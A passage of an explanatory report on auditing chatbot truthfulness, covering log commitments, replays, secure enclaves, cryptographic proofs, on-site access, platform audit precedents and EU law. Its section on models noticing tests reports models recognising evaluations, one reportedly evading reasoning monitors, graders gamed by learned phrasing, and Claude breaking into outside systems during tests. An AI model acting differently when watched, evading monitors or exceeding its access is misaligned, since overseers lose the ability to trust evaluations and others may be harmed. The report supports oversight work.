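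Godinot and colleagues built and tested the protocol for systems that give yes-or-no answers. They expect it to extend to other measures whenever the effect of changing one answer can be calculated. This is easy for a falsehood rate, since changing one of 3,000 answers shifts the rate by at most a thirtieth of a percentage point, although free-text answers create other difficulties.

The canaries would work differently, because a chatbot can answer the same question in many ways and a new wording doesn't prove manipulation. The auditor would have to compare error rates. Suppose it finds 50 questions that the public product answers falsely about 80% of the time. An honest replay should give about 40 false answers, and the count would rarely fall outside 34 to 46 by chance. If the developer had corrected half of the false answers, the replay would give about 20.

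Text also takes much more space than a yes or no. The largest database in the published timings was 8 gibibytes, which could hold about 4 million answers of 2 kilobytes each. One retrieval took 3.6 seconds, so 3,000 would take about three hours if each fetched a whole answer. The developer would also have to generate millions of answers that nobody would read.

More fundamentally, the developer still sees the whole candidate set. With 3,000 known questions, it could hire doctors and lawyers to correct the answers. Doing this for 4 million questions would be too expensive, but the developer could run its best model and an automated fact-checker over all of them. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that the provider can improve its answers across the whole set. Their alternative is to have the model process encrypted questions, which would hide the questions completely but is currently slow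 and often requires changes to the model.

Recorded answers don't need this protection if the developer published its root before the draw, because knowing which records the auditor wants doesn't then let the developer change them.

### Questions the developer could not prepare for

Luck and colleagues found that a model's certificate may not hold on fresh data if the provider knew the test data beforehand. To keep the test data independent of the model, they have the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws the data at random from the population of interest. The provider then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the auditor that the committed model passed, without revealing the model.

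They also work out how many test questions this needs. Let t be an error rate that should earn a pass, δ a margin and n the number of questions. The model passes if its error rate in the test is at most t + δ. A model with a true error rate of t or less will then wrongly fail, and one with a true rate above t + 2δ will wrongly pass, with a probability of at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 questions and a margin of two percentage points, or 40,000 and a margin of one point, both risks are below 0.1%.

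Those margins are too wide for the example certificate, which has to pass a model with a falsehood rate of 1.5% and fail one above 2%. That requires a δ of a quarter of a percentage point, and for risks of 0.1% the formula gives about 608,000 questions. This number is high because the formula works for any error rate. An exact calculation for rates this low gives about 26,000. The example certificate needs only 3,000 because it allows much higher risks of error.

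Luck and colleagues assume the auditor has the correct answer to every test question, so the proof can include the grading. Nobody has a list of correct answers for a chatbot's traffic. The proof could establish that the committed model wrote the answers, as in IMMACULATE, but people or another AI model would have to grade them separately.

The requirement for fresh data is hard to meet with replays, because the developer has had every logged question since a user typed it. Suppose the developer trains a new model in March on January's conversations, and the auditor replays January's questions in April. The model may have learned the right answers to those questions and still make mistakes on others. Drawing the questions at random would not prevent this.

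The auditor can avoid most of this problem by replaying only questions that users asked after the developer committed to the model. If the developer commits on 31 December, questions from January to March are new to the model, and the auditor can safely replay them on it in April. The commitment also has to cover the hidden instructions and any stored material the model consults. Otherwise the developer could leave the model unchanged and add a file of corrected answers. If the developer updates the model in February, it has to commit again, and only questions asked after that count as new to the updated version.

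Luck and colleagues also warn against reusing test data that the provider has seen, so the auditor needs new questions for each audit. Live traffic contains new questions from users every day.

### Models that notice a test

Even if the developer is honest, the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (October 2025) that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. In one exchange it told them, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

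More recent models also show signs of this. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. OpenAI later added a note that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

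OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), the card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that the earlier model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it, and forecasts that future versions will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course. An auditor can't assume that a model is unaware of a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

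Noticing a test doesn't necessarily make a model more truthful. But it might search more carefully, hedge more or decline hard questions, and each of these would lower the falsehood rate. Suppose a model gives false answers to 3% of ordinary questions but only 1% when it suspects a test. If it recognises three quarters of the replays, they will show

¼ × 3% + ¾ × 1% = 1.5%.

The model would probably pass, although no one had altered an answer or substituted another model.

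Questions from real traffic should reduce the problem. Invented tests often contain an unusually neat scenario or an obvious trap, while a real user might misspell the drug's name and mention her mother's birthday. OpenAI already uses real requests in some of its safety tests. It compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on challenging production requests, and the system card describes a simulation based on internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

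Replayed questions can still contain clues that they are replays. De-identification may leave blanks where names used to be, a conversation may mention January when the current date is in April, or an uploaded file may be missing. The auditor can restore the original date and tools, replace names with realistic invented ones, and then test whether a classifier can tell the replays from current traffic, as with planted queries. Even if it can't, the model may detect a clue that the classifier missed.

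The developer's software can recognise replays more easily than the model can, because it can search the log for an identical question. Rewording the questions would prevent exact matches but might make the questions easier or harder to answer. Recorded answers avoid both problems. The woman who asked about ibuprofen was a real user, and when the model answered her, nobody knew yet whether the auditor would select her conversation.

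### Which evidence supports which claim

The wording of a certificate should depend on which answers the auditor graded and what else it checked. The table covers cases where the auditor sampled at random from a complete log and the results were below the 2% limit.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Recorded answers under a published root | Less than 2% of the answers in the log are false |
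| Recorded answers, plus outside copies that match the log | Less than 2% of the answers users received from January to March were false |
| Recorded answers, matching copies and proofs of which model answered | The same, with Model A as the source of the answers |
| Replays on a model committed before the questions arrived | Under test conditions, Model A answers less than 2% of such questions falsely |
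| Recorded and replayed answers with similar falsehood rates | Model A is likely to do about as well next quarter, if neither it nor its users' questions change much |

A certifier that wants to tell the public what users experienced should base the certificate on recorded answers and use replays as a check. If 45 of 3,000 recorded answers are false, the replays should produce about 27 to 63 false answers. A count above that range suggests that someone edited or removed false answers, or that the model has become worse since. A count below it suggests that the model detected the test, a better model answered, or the developer has fixed a fault. In either case, the auditor should look for the cause before issuing a certificate, even if both rates are below the limit.

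An unreleased model has no recorded answers, so the best traffic-based evidence available comes from replaying to it the questions that users asked an older model. The certificate should then state that the answers came from a test, and expire once the new model has enough traffic to sample.

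## Drawing and grading the sample inside a secure enclave

Human graders would have to read users' private conversations, and heavy redaction can make a sample hard to use, as it did in the New York Times case. A complete record may also include developers' secrets, such as the hidden instructions they give the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors need access deep enough to support their conclusions and secure enough to reassure the company. One of its suggestions is to have AI analyse information too sensitive to share. The AI could analyse a traffic sample inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that runs fixed code on data its operator can't read or alter. The enclave would take in the conversations and output only counts.

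### How an enclave proves what it is running

Whoever operates a computer can normally read its memory and change its programs. In an enclave, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. The key stays inside the chip, so an operator who inspects the memory finds only encrypted data.

Encryption doesn't help if the program in the enclave is rigged, so outsiders also need to verify which program is running. They do this through remote attestation, which *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip that the chip uses to derive a private signing key, and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the application. The chip signs the hashes, so outsiders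 can detect any change to the grading program.

The auditor has to know which software a hash stands for. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code and get a file with the same hash. The auditor also sends the enclave a new random number to include in the signed statement, so the operator can't reuse an old one. The statement also contains a public key that the enclave has just created, and only that enclave can read data encrypted with the key.

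### A full run

For the example certificate, an audit in an enclave could go as follows:

1. Before the quarter begins, the auditor publishes a commitment to its selection and grading code. The auditor then can't adjust the grading later, and the developer can't train its model to please the grader.
2. After the developer has published the quarter's last root, the auditor reveals the code. Both sides check that it follows the certifier's rules and sends out nothing but the agreed counts.
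3. One side starts an enclave with this code. Each side requests a signed statement and compares the hashes with its own.
4. The enclave takes in the published roots and the seed from a public beacon, and computes the 3,000 positions.
5. The developer encrypts those records and their Merkle proofs with the enclave's key and sends them in. The enclave counts any missing or mismatched record as a falsehood.
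6. A language model inside the enclave grades the other answers.
7. The enclave releases a signed report, then deletes everything else and shuts down.

The report might show that the enclave drew 3,000 records, opened 2,998 and counted 45 as false, including the two it couldn't open. It would also list the roots, the seed and the hash of the code. Anyone could compare these with the published values, so neither side would gain by giving the enclave false values.

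The side that hosts the enclave can switch it off. If the developer hosted it and saw a failing count of 48, it could claim that the machine had crashed and run the audit again. The same seed would select the same records, but a language model may grade an answer differently the second time, and one changed grade could turn the failure into a pass. To prevent this, the enclave can encrypt its report so that only the auditor can open it, and the certifier can publish the number of runs.

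Counts can also reveal something about individuals if an auditor receives enough of them. An auditor who could request any breakdown might ask for the number of false answers about a rare disease, in Welsh, on one particular evening. Both sides should therefore agree on a fixed list of outputs when they approve the code.

### What existing systems have demonstrated

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for using private data without sharing it, tested an enclave in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. They used the small public model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and preparing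 and approving the computation took the rest. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the test did not reach the main goal of protecting both organisations' real secrets.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that runs a safety test on a model in an enclave and publishes the signed result. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), so it produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. If grading an answer took 2,000 tokens, grading 3,000 answers in the enclave at these rates would cost about $350 instead of $7 and take one machine 38 days.

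Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. They expect an enclave with a suitable GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

Google DeepMind used such a GPU in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of a Gemini model in which Google couldn't see the evaluators' questions and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own. Trask and colleagues cite a figure from the chip maker NVIDIA that puts the computing overhead at under 5%.

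Outsiders still had to trust Google more than the design intends. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service that hosted the enclave, and signed and verified the attestation report. Nobody outside Google could reproduce the operating system builds, and the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

The pilots also protected different information than a traffic audit would. The evaluators hid their questions from Google, and AVERI's staff could decrypt the answers and grade them. In a traffic audit, the developer already has the conversations, and the aim is to grade them without showing them to the auditor's staff. The double-blind method fits replays better. If the committed model answers inside an enclave, nobody at the developer can correct its answers before the auditor gets them.

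The closest precedent for grading private conversations is Google's Recorder app, which transcribes speech on Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google learns what people record without reading the transcripts. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A separate enclave holds the decryption keys and releases them only to those programs. One of the programs runs a small language model that sorts transcripts by topic, and Google receives only the totals.

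The system adds random noise to the totals under a rule called differential privacy. At the setting in Google's published example, ε = 1, one user's data can change the probability of any given output by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7. With a standard method of adding noise to a count, this setting would turn a true count of 45 into 48 or more about 4% of the time, and the model would wrongly fail. A certifier could reasonably publish the exact total, which reveals very little about any one of 3,000 unnamed people, and add noise only to breakdowns by subject.

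Recorder shows that an enclave can process enough conversations, since it handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch (Tandon 2026, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*). But its model has only 4 billion parameters and sorts transcripts by topic, which is much easier than checking facts. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a model in the enclave could also rate the accuracy of Recorder's summaries, which Tandon still lists as future work. Google runs the system for its own use, and only on transcripts from users who turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, so the transcripts aren't a random sample from all users.

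A 2026 proposal for an "auditor in a box" focuses on how two parties agree on the code. Both sign a plan that lists the inputs, every processing step and the permitted outputs, and an openly available language model carries it out in an enclave. The developer could also store encrypted conversations from customers with zero-retention agreements, and only the enclave would have the key. An auditor could then sample traffic that developers now discard, though some customers would object to any storage. A demonstration runs in a real enclave but doesn't yet protect users' data properly.

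NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

### Proofs and shared computation

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could replace the enclave. The developer would run the agreed grader on the 3,000 selected records itself, then prove that the records match the root and that the grader marked 45 of them false. The auditor would not have to trust the enclave's chip or see any of the conversations.

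In 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proposed ZkAudit, a system for audits that reveal neither the model nor the data. In 2025, Franzese and colleagues published a method for certifying a model's fairness on the data it receives in use, which is closer to a traffic audit. Godinot and colleagues review both and note that cryptographic methods offer strong guarantees but may add a lot of computation.

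Generating such proofs has been very slow for language models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds on 32 processor threads to prove a calculation by the smallest GPT-2 on 16 tokens, excluding the time to check the proof. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, an earlier system called zkLLM took 388 seconds per proof in tests reported by *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The same paper offers a method that takes milliseconds but checks only a sampled path through the model's calculation.

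Newer systems are fast enough for an audit. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 32-billion-parameter model's calculation on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. If grading each answer took that many tokens, proving all 3,000 gradings would take about 77 hours on one GPU and cost about $190.

But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they could leak information about the conversations. Solberg leaves a zero-knowledge layer for future work. Sable also needs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which chooses the same next token as the original only 86% of the time. This mismatch matters less for a grader than for a public chatbot, because the certifier can test the whole-number version and use it from the start.

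Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that proves calculations by a model with 400 billion parameters while hiding its weights. By default, each proof covers only one token of the model's output. That would be enough for a grader that answers "true" or "false", but such a grader couldn't reason about the evidence first. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one GPU, in blocks of 1,024, so 3,000 blocks would take about eight hours. Many conversations are longer than one block.

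Secure multiparty computation divides private data among several computers so that none of them can read it. Suppose two servers need to count the falsehoods among three answers with marks of 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means false. The grader splits each mark into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, ignoring hundreds:

| Mark | Server A gets | Server B gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 64 |
| 0 | 82 | 18 |
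| 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total, ignoring hundreds | 24 | 78 |

The two totals add up to 102. Dropping the hundred leaves 2, the number of falsehoods. The individual marks stay hidden unless the servers share their numbers.

Addition is easy because each server can do it alone. Running a language model also takes an enormous number of multiplications, and the servers have to exchange messages to do them. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes the overhead as significant, and communication as a large part of it. For now, the method is better suited to adding up marks than to grading answers.

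| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Extra cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with a GPU | The chip makers, the attestation service and the approved code | Under 5%, according to NVIDIA |
| Enclave without a GPU | The same | About 48 times the price in Schnabl and colleagues' tests |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | 41 to 50 times the computing time for Sable, without zero knowledge |
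| Multiparty computation | That the computers' operators don't collude | Significant, much of it communication |

An enclave with a GPU is the cheapest way to run a grader on private conversations. But grading a sample of only 3,000 conversations would take up a small part of an audit's budget even if it required fifty times as much computing. If zero-knowledge versions reach similar speeds, a certifier would have little financial reason to prefer enclaves.

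### Trusting the chip

Attestation is worthless if someone other than the chip can use its signing key. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking an enclave's guarantees would normally take collusion between the operator and the manufacturer, which assumes they are separate companies. Google plans to move its Recorder analysis to accelerators that may include its own TPU chips. That may be fine for Recorder, but if an audit of Google ran on TPUs, the developer being audited would also be the chip maker.

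Researchers have also found weaknesses in every major kind of enclave. Some of these weaknesses let an operator with physical access learn protected data or interfere with the results. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, acknowledge that Google's system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as how long a program takes to run. Manufacturers fix many weaknesses with updates. The signed statement includes the software version, so an auditor can refuse machines that lack the updates.

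How much a weakness in the enclave matters depends on who hosts it. If the developer does, a forged result is a greater danger than a leak, because the developer already has the conversations, wants to pass, and has physical access to the machine. If an independent cloud company hosts the enclave, forgery is less likely, but a leak would expose users' conversations to another company.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different manufacturers. A developer would then have to break all of them to forge matching results, though breaking one would be enough to leak the data. This tradeoff is worthwhile for an audit on the developer's own machines, since the developer has little to learn from a leak. An audit could also combine enclaves with cryptography to rely less on any one party. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* proposes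 this combination for adding up private data.

### Errors that no human can see

The grader inside the enclave will make mistakes, and nobody outside can read the conversations to find them. Suppose it catches 80% of false answers and wrongly marks 1% of true ones as false. If 45 of the 3,000 answers are false, it will mark about 36 of those and about 30 true answers, for a total of 66. The model would fail with a measured falsehood rate of 2.2%, although its true rate is 1.5%.

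If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, it can correct for them. Let d be the share of answers marked false, c the share of false answers that the grader catches, and b the share of true answers that it wrongly marks. The falsehood rate is then

p = (d − b)/(c − b).

In the example this gives (2.2% − 1%)/(80% − 1%), or about 1.5%.

The auditor can measure b and c on conversations that people are allowed to read, such as its own planted queries and those that volunteers share. This takes a lot of human grading. If the auditor tests the grader on 3,000 true answers and the grader wrongly marks 30, the margin of error on b alone shifts p by up to 0.45 percentage points, nearly the whole gap between a model at 1.5% and the 2% limit. With 30,000 true answers, the shift falls to about 0.14 points. The grader may also do worse on private conversations than on volunteered ones, and the test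 would not reveal this.

Searching the web from inside an enclave could also expose private information. OpenAI let its automated grader search the web, but a grader in an enclave would have to send search terms outside it, and these could reveal a user's illness or employer. The enclave could hold a reference library instead, but it would soon go out of date, and answers about recent events would be hard to check.

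A developer could also exploit a grader that it can study in advance. Its model might learn that a phrase such as "according to current clinical guidelines" makes the grader more lenient, even if no one intends it. Keeping the grader's code secret until the last root is public helps for one quarter, but the developer will know the grader by the next. The certifier could approve several graders and use the seed to choose one, so a trick would have to work on all of them.

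A certifier probably shouldn't rely on an automated grader alone when one answer can decide the result. It could have people regrade a few hundred of the sampled answers on the developer's premises and use the enclave for the rest.

### What the enclave never receives

Attestation covers the code and its result, but it can't show that the input was complete. If answers were missing from the log, the enclave would still issue a correctly signed report, but about the wrong population. The log could also contain invented records, and Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't stop someone from uploading fake data.

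The developer could close much of this gap by also running the chatbot in enclaves. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the user receives each answer with a signed statement linking the answer to the question, the model and the model's audit result. If the same enclave added every exchange to the hash tree before releasing the answer, the developer couldn't use that enclave to answer a user without logging the exchange.

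The developer could still answer some users from ordinary servers, so the user's app would have to reject answers that lacked a signed statement. The developer usually writes the app too, so outsiders would need to inspect it or supply their own. The largest models also need many GPUs working together, and Trask and colleagues describe enclaves on that scale as the next step. An auditor today would still need planted queries and receipts to test what goes into the enclave.

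## On-site access and the legal power to demand it

An enclave can only grade the records that the developer sends it. An auditor can learn what happens to conversations before that by examining the systems that produce the log at the developer's offices.

### What an auditor can do on the premises

Someone who receives an exported file can check the records in it and ask about the rest. An auditor on site can follow the traffic from the servers that answer users to the table used as the sampling frame. For example, the auditor can pick a past hour at random and count the answers at each stage.

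| Stage | Answers |
|---|---|
| Sent to users | 400,000 |
| Received by the logging service | 399,900 |
| In long-term storage | 399,900 |
| In the table prepared for the audit | 391,900 |

The logging service missed 100 answers, or 0.025%, which is within the 0.08% that the example certificate allows. The table is missing another 8,000, or 2%. The auditor reads the program that builds the table and finds a rule that excludes conversations users have complained about. The engineers may have had a good reason for the rule, but an auditor with only the exported table would not have known the rule existed.

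The excluded answers are still in storage, so the auditor can grade some of them too. If 1.5% of the sampled answers from the table are false, and 30 of 300 excluded answers are, the overall rate is about

0.98 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 10% ≈ 1.7%.

If the auditor had not seen any excluded answers, it would have had only the earlier range of 1.47% to 3.47%. The upper confidence bound, with sampling error in both groups allowed for, is slightly over 2%, so a model that passed on the developer's table fails.

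Reading the code also shows where the developer computes the hashes. If the server that answers the user also hashes the answer, later programs can't alter the text unnoticed. A "clean-up" step that runs before the hashing, however, could change answers before they are hashed. The auditor also has to confirm that the servers are running the same code the auditor read, which reproducible builds make possible.

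The auditor should run the selection query itself, because an engineer who runs it as a favour may use a copy of the table that leaves out closed accounts. The developer could still set up the database so that a query for the full table returns a filtered version. The auditor can detect this by comparing the number of records returned with the number the developer published alongside its roots.

Auditors find some faults only by following up an odd record. Suppose 12 of the 3,000 sampled records don't name a model. An auditor who has only been sent a file can only ask why. An auditor on the premises can look up the same 12 requests in the server records, find that a smaller backup model answered them while the main one was overloaded, and search for every other case. Interviews can reveal such faults sooner. The engineers who repair the logging system probably know which parts of it fail,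 and the auditor can ask several of them separately which logs they switched off during the quarter.

A developer can overlook part of its own records even when it is looking for problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The missed set appears to have been outside the original 141,000. If so, no sample of those transcripts would have included the fourth incident.

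### What on-site access costs

The auditor depends on its host for a desk, a computer, accounts and directions. It can trace every system it knows about and still miss a separate log that nobody mentioned, so planted queries and receipts remain necessary. The host can also see what records the auditor opens, which is a problem if the developer hasn't yet committed to the log.

Live access also exposes more people than a sample does. An auditor who can query the whole log could read any user's conversations, and so could a hacker who stole the auditor's password. The developer can reduce this risk by letting the auditor run counts on the whole log but read the text of selected records only, and by keeping a list of every query. To protect the developer's own secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive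 nondisclosure agreement.

Such agreements may also prevent the auditor from publishing evidence that affects its conclusion, so readers have to trust the conclusion without seeing that evidence.

### EY's examination of Meta's figures

No auditor has published a falsehood rate from a chatbot's full log, but accountants have examined a similar error rate at Meta. The company samples views on Facebook and Instagram to estimate "prevalence", the share that show content breaking its rules.

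Meta promised an outside assessment in 2020 and chose the accounting firm EY. Sarang (2020) later wrote in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* that Meta had walked EY through its systems and supplied the data and evidence EY requested.

Meta drew the samples. It takes random or stratified samples of views and has at least two people review each item, with a third to settle disagreements, according to its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). For the last quarter of 2021, it estimated that 0.02% to 0.03% of Facebook views showed hate speech. For rarer violations, it published only an upper limit, such as 0.05% for terrorist propaganda.

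EY concluded in May 2022 that Meta's controls were suitably designed and that Meta had calculated the metrics fairly in all material respects. It gave no opinion on whether Meta's reviewers had labelled content correctly, or on the appendix in which Meta describes its sampling. A certifier that relied on an equivalent opinion would know that the developer had followed its own procedures and calculated the results properly, but it would still depend on the developer's sample and grading.

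The controls were still worth examining. Meta (2022) says it checks whether its enforcement, measurement and reporting systems agree, and computes each metric at least twice, the second time with separate validation scripts. These checks should catch lost data and programming errors, but they can't catch a biased sample because both calculations would use the same sample.

Meta also measured prevalence only in parts of its products that account for more than 90% of views, and not in every language. If 10% of views were missing and the measured rate were 0.03%, the missing views would need a rate of 0.33%, eleven times as high, for the overall rate to be twice the measured one. That may be unlikely, but EY's opinion does not rule it out.

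According to Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023), EY's testing ran from October 2021 to March 2022, so some of it took place while Meta was producing the figures. Meta knew which quarter EY would examine, since Sarang named it publicly on 20 October, less than three weeks after the quarter began. There is no sign that Meta was more careful than usual that quarter. A certifier should still avoid the mistake of Phar-Mor's auditors by naming the period only after it has ended.

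### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate, which is the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that YouTube takes the sample of views itself and sends the videos for review. When YouTube introduced the rate in 2021, the NZ Herald reported that nobody had independently audited it. The newspaper also pointed out that the rate might fall simply because YouTube judged fewer videos to break its rules.

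Later that year Google paid Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to review the method. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, called it "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". He read internal documents and questioned YouTube's staff, but he had no access to the underlying data, the code or the programs that select the samples. He also did not evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions. He therefore reviewed the method's design but did not audit the rate.

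The design is good, and a truthfulness auditor could borrow it. Software gives videos a risk score, and YouTube divides views into five groups (strata), four based on the score and one for unscored videos. It samples the riskier groups more heavily, then weights each group's result by its share of all views. Barnett's report gives a rate of 0.18% for early 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points.

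Suppose an auditor uses a fact-checking model to divide a log into a low-risk group with 80% of answers and a high-risk group with 20%. The falsehood rates, which the auditor doesn't yet know, are 0.5% and 5.5%. If it draws 1,500 answers from each group, the estimate should come to about

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5.5% = 1.5%.

This is as accurate as a simple random sample of about 4,200 answers, so the auditor has more than a quarter less grading to do. A poor fact-checker would reduce this saving but would not bias the estimate, as long as the auditor samples at random within each group.

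The auditor also has to know the true size of each group. If the developer reported that only 10% of answers were high-risk, the same samples would give 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5%, or 1.0%. Barnett could not check for this kind of error because he did not have the data, but an auditor on the premises could count the groups.

The auditor for another YouTube figure, the Advertiser Safety Error Rate, was hired differently. The Media Rating Council, a US body that accredits audience measurement, accredits the figure, and Google says the council also hired the outside auditor. In a May letter to Google, the council's director confirmed that the accreditation would continue (Ivie, 2026). A truthfulness certifier could also hire the auditor directly, which would remove some of the pressure that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat.

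### What EU law lets an auditor demand

Meta and Google admitted these reviewers voluntarily. The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. A chatbot is covered only if it is part of a designated service or the Commission designates it separately.

Article 37 of the Act requires these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditor access to "all relevant data and premises" and answer its questions, and they must not undermine its work. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor can't examine something, its report must explain why, much as a financial auditor reports a scope limitation.

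Under the detailed rules in Delegated Regulation 2024/436, the company must describe its internal controls, algorithms and relevant computer systems before testing starts. The auditor chooses its methods and must reach a reasonable level of assurance. If it uses samples, it must choose their size and selection method so that the data are representative, taking into account factors such as changes to the service during the audited period. The regulation doesn't require a public seed or a commitment to the data before the draw.

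These rules probably let an auditor draw from user logs when the logs are relevant to a duty under the Act. Designated companies must assess and reduce certain serious risks, including risks to public health, so an auditor testing whether a company had reduced the risk from a chatbot's false medical answers would have a strong argument for seeing a sample of the logs. But the Act sets no maximum falsehood rate, and an auditor therefore could not use Article 37 only to measure that rate for a certificate.

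In practice these audits can look much like EY's work at Meta. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), which covers 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024, begins with Google's own statement of where YouTube complied, followed by the accountants' report. The published version leaves out confidential information. Companies may do this, but they must explain what they removed and send the complete report to the regulators, who can act on evidence the public doesn't see.

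The Digital Services Act also lets the Commission itself inspect a designated company's premises, copy records, demand explanations of the company's computer systems and algorithms, and bring outside experts.

The EU's AI Act applies to the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, which include those behind the main chatbots. Three articles matter most here:

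- Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including its source code.
- Article 93 lets it require changes and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

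A developer that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 would be useful for replays, because the Commission's experts could put their own questions to the model. But it gives them access only to the model and doesn't mention records of what users were told. The Commission could try to obtain a sample of conversations under Article 91, for instance while investigating a serious incident. It would have to show that it needed them to assess compliance, though, and the Act doesn't require general-purpose models to keep falsehoods below any set rate. None of these three articles lets a private certifier demand anything. Under current law, an auditor who wants to sample a chatbot's log for a truthfulness certificate generally needs the developer's permission.

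### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about particular systems. In January 2026 the best existing practice was at level 1, which the authors recommend as a baseline for the most capable AI. At level 2, auditors get more non-public information and assess the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter, but levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

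An auditor who grades an exported file would be near level 1, and one who reads the logging code and interviews engineers would be closer to level 2. Proving that a developer served no users from an unlogged server would require something like level 4, so a certificate should state its level. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own measures, whereas EY checked measures that Meta had chosen. They want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which could happen in a traffic audit if the developer rewrote its logging software.

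METR's work at Anthropic shows how much difference access can make. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers saw the internal version of the risk report but none of the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

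Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. Reviewers who have only a company's report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they can't look for evidence the company omitted. Similarly, an auditor who has only an exported file can't find the conversations missing from it.

By then Anthropic had agreed to much deeper access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026),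 Anthropic can no longer veto publication.

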